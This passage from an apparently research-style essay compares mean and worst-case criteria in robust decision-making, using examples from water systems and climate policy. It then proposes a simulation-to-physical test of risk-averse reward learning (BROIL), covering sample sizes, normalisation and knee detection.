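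| Waas river, flood damage | 11 | 3,000 | 98% | 2 |
| Waas river, casualties | 11 | 3,000 | 100% | 1 |

For casualties on the Waas, a hypothetical river based on part of the Rhine delta, one option has both the best mean and the best worst case, so there is no trade-off. For Adelaide's water supply, rankings by mean and by worst case agreed less often than two random rankings would, although ties may account for part of this. The two measures can therefore conflict strongly in one system and hardly at all in another. The options came from earlier studies that optimised them for other goals, such as cost and emissions, so a search aimed at the mean and the worst case might find a larger frontier.

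The trade-off can also change within a single system. One of McPhail and colleagues' measures is how far an option's worse outcomes fall below its median. At Lake Como, with the same policies and climate scenarios, this measure and the mean ranked 92% of policy pairs in the same order when the goal was to prevent floods, but only 11% when it was to supply irrigation water.

The time horizon also matters. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best policy under a given model. Minimising the largest regret and minimising the average regret lead to similar policies until 2050, but those policies then reach net negative emissions at different dates. A benchmark that stopped in 2050 would have shown little conflict between the two criteria.

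Some comparisons show no conflict. McPhail and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Lempert and Collins in which three approaches, ranging from maximising expected utility to taking precautions, gave similar results. They also cite work by Herman and colleagues (2015) in which the choice of measure could significantly change the preferred option.

There is also some evidence against copying a level of caution from a benchmark. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) tests decision rules that guard against errors in estimated probabilities to different degrees. No rule was best everywhere, and the best degree of robustness had to be worked out separately for each criterion, so the preferred setting can change even for the same task.

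### A test that could settle it

Researchers could test the claims on pairs of tasks, each made up of a simulation and its physical counterpart. For TrashBot, they would lay out a real floor with the same litter and grey border as the simulated one, and describe both with the same three features. They wouldn't need to know the true reward, because a policy's position on the plot depends only on its feature counts and the posterior.

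Researchers could keep the number of physical trials manageable by counting the features over perhaps 100 runs of each policy, then scoring those counts under thousands of reward functions. Eleven values of λ would take 1,100 runs for each training seed. In Javed and colleagues' Reacher experiment, the time the arm spent at the target had a standard deviation of about 60 steps. If real runs varied as much, the average over 100 runs would have a standard error of about 6 steps.

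The researchers should fix α and the normalisation of the rewards, including the zero point, before they see any results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that adding a constant to every feature doesn't change the best plan for expected reward but can change a risk-averse plan. They tried measuring reward relative to the initial state, to the feature counts in training, and to the expected reward over any trajectory. Any of these could work as long as both tasks in a pair use the same one.

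Each pair needs two comparisons. In the first, the physical robot keeps the posterior from the simulation, so any change in the frontier comes from the physical environment or from training. In the second, the robot learns a new posterior from demonstrations on the real floor, so different evidence can also change the frontier. A NeurIPS referee suggested a test similar to the first, transferring a learned reward function to a new environment, and expected BROIL to do well on it.

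To avoid optimistic estimates, the researchers should choose policies on one set of about 2,000 posterior samples and score them on another. They should space the settings evenly by the logarithm of the exchange rate between expected and worst-case return, not by λ. They also need several training runs per setting, because one badly trained policy can hide a knee in the curve. A few widely spaced points on a smooth curve can also look like a knee. They should publish the expected and worst-case return of every policy. *How robust is a robust policy?*, which compares five robustness measures on European energy policy, finds that keeping the average and the spread separate gives very valuable information about the trade-off.

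To test whether λ carries over, the researchers would let people choose a policy in the simulation, apply the same λ to the real task, and check whether those people would also choose the resulting policy. To test whether the knee stays at a similar exchange rate, they would compare its location in each simulation with its location in the physical counterpart. With five pairs, there are 120 ways to match simulations to real tasks. If the knee's locations in simulation and in the real task were unrelated, the correct matching would have only a 1 in 120 chance of giving the smallest total difference.

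Estimating how often real frontiers have a knee requires a different sample. Researchers would have to define a knee in advance, for example as a threefold rise in the exchange rate that appears in 95% of resampled posteriors, and draw the tasks from a list of real jobs without first checking for a trade-off. If none of ten such tasks had a knee, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of real tasks with one would still be about a quarter.
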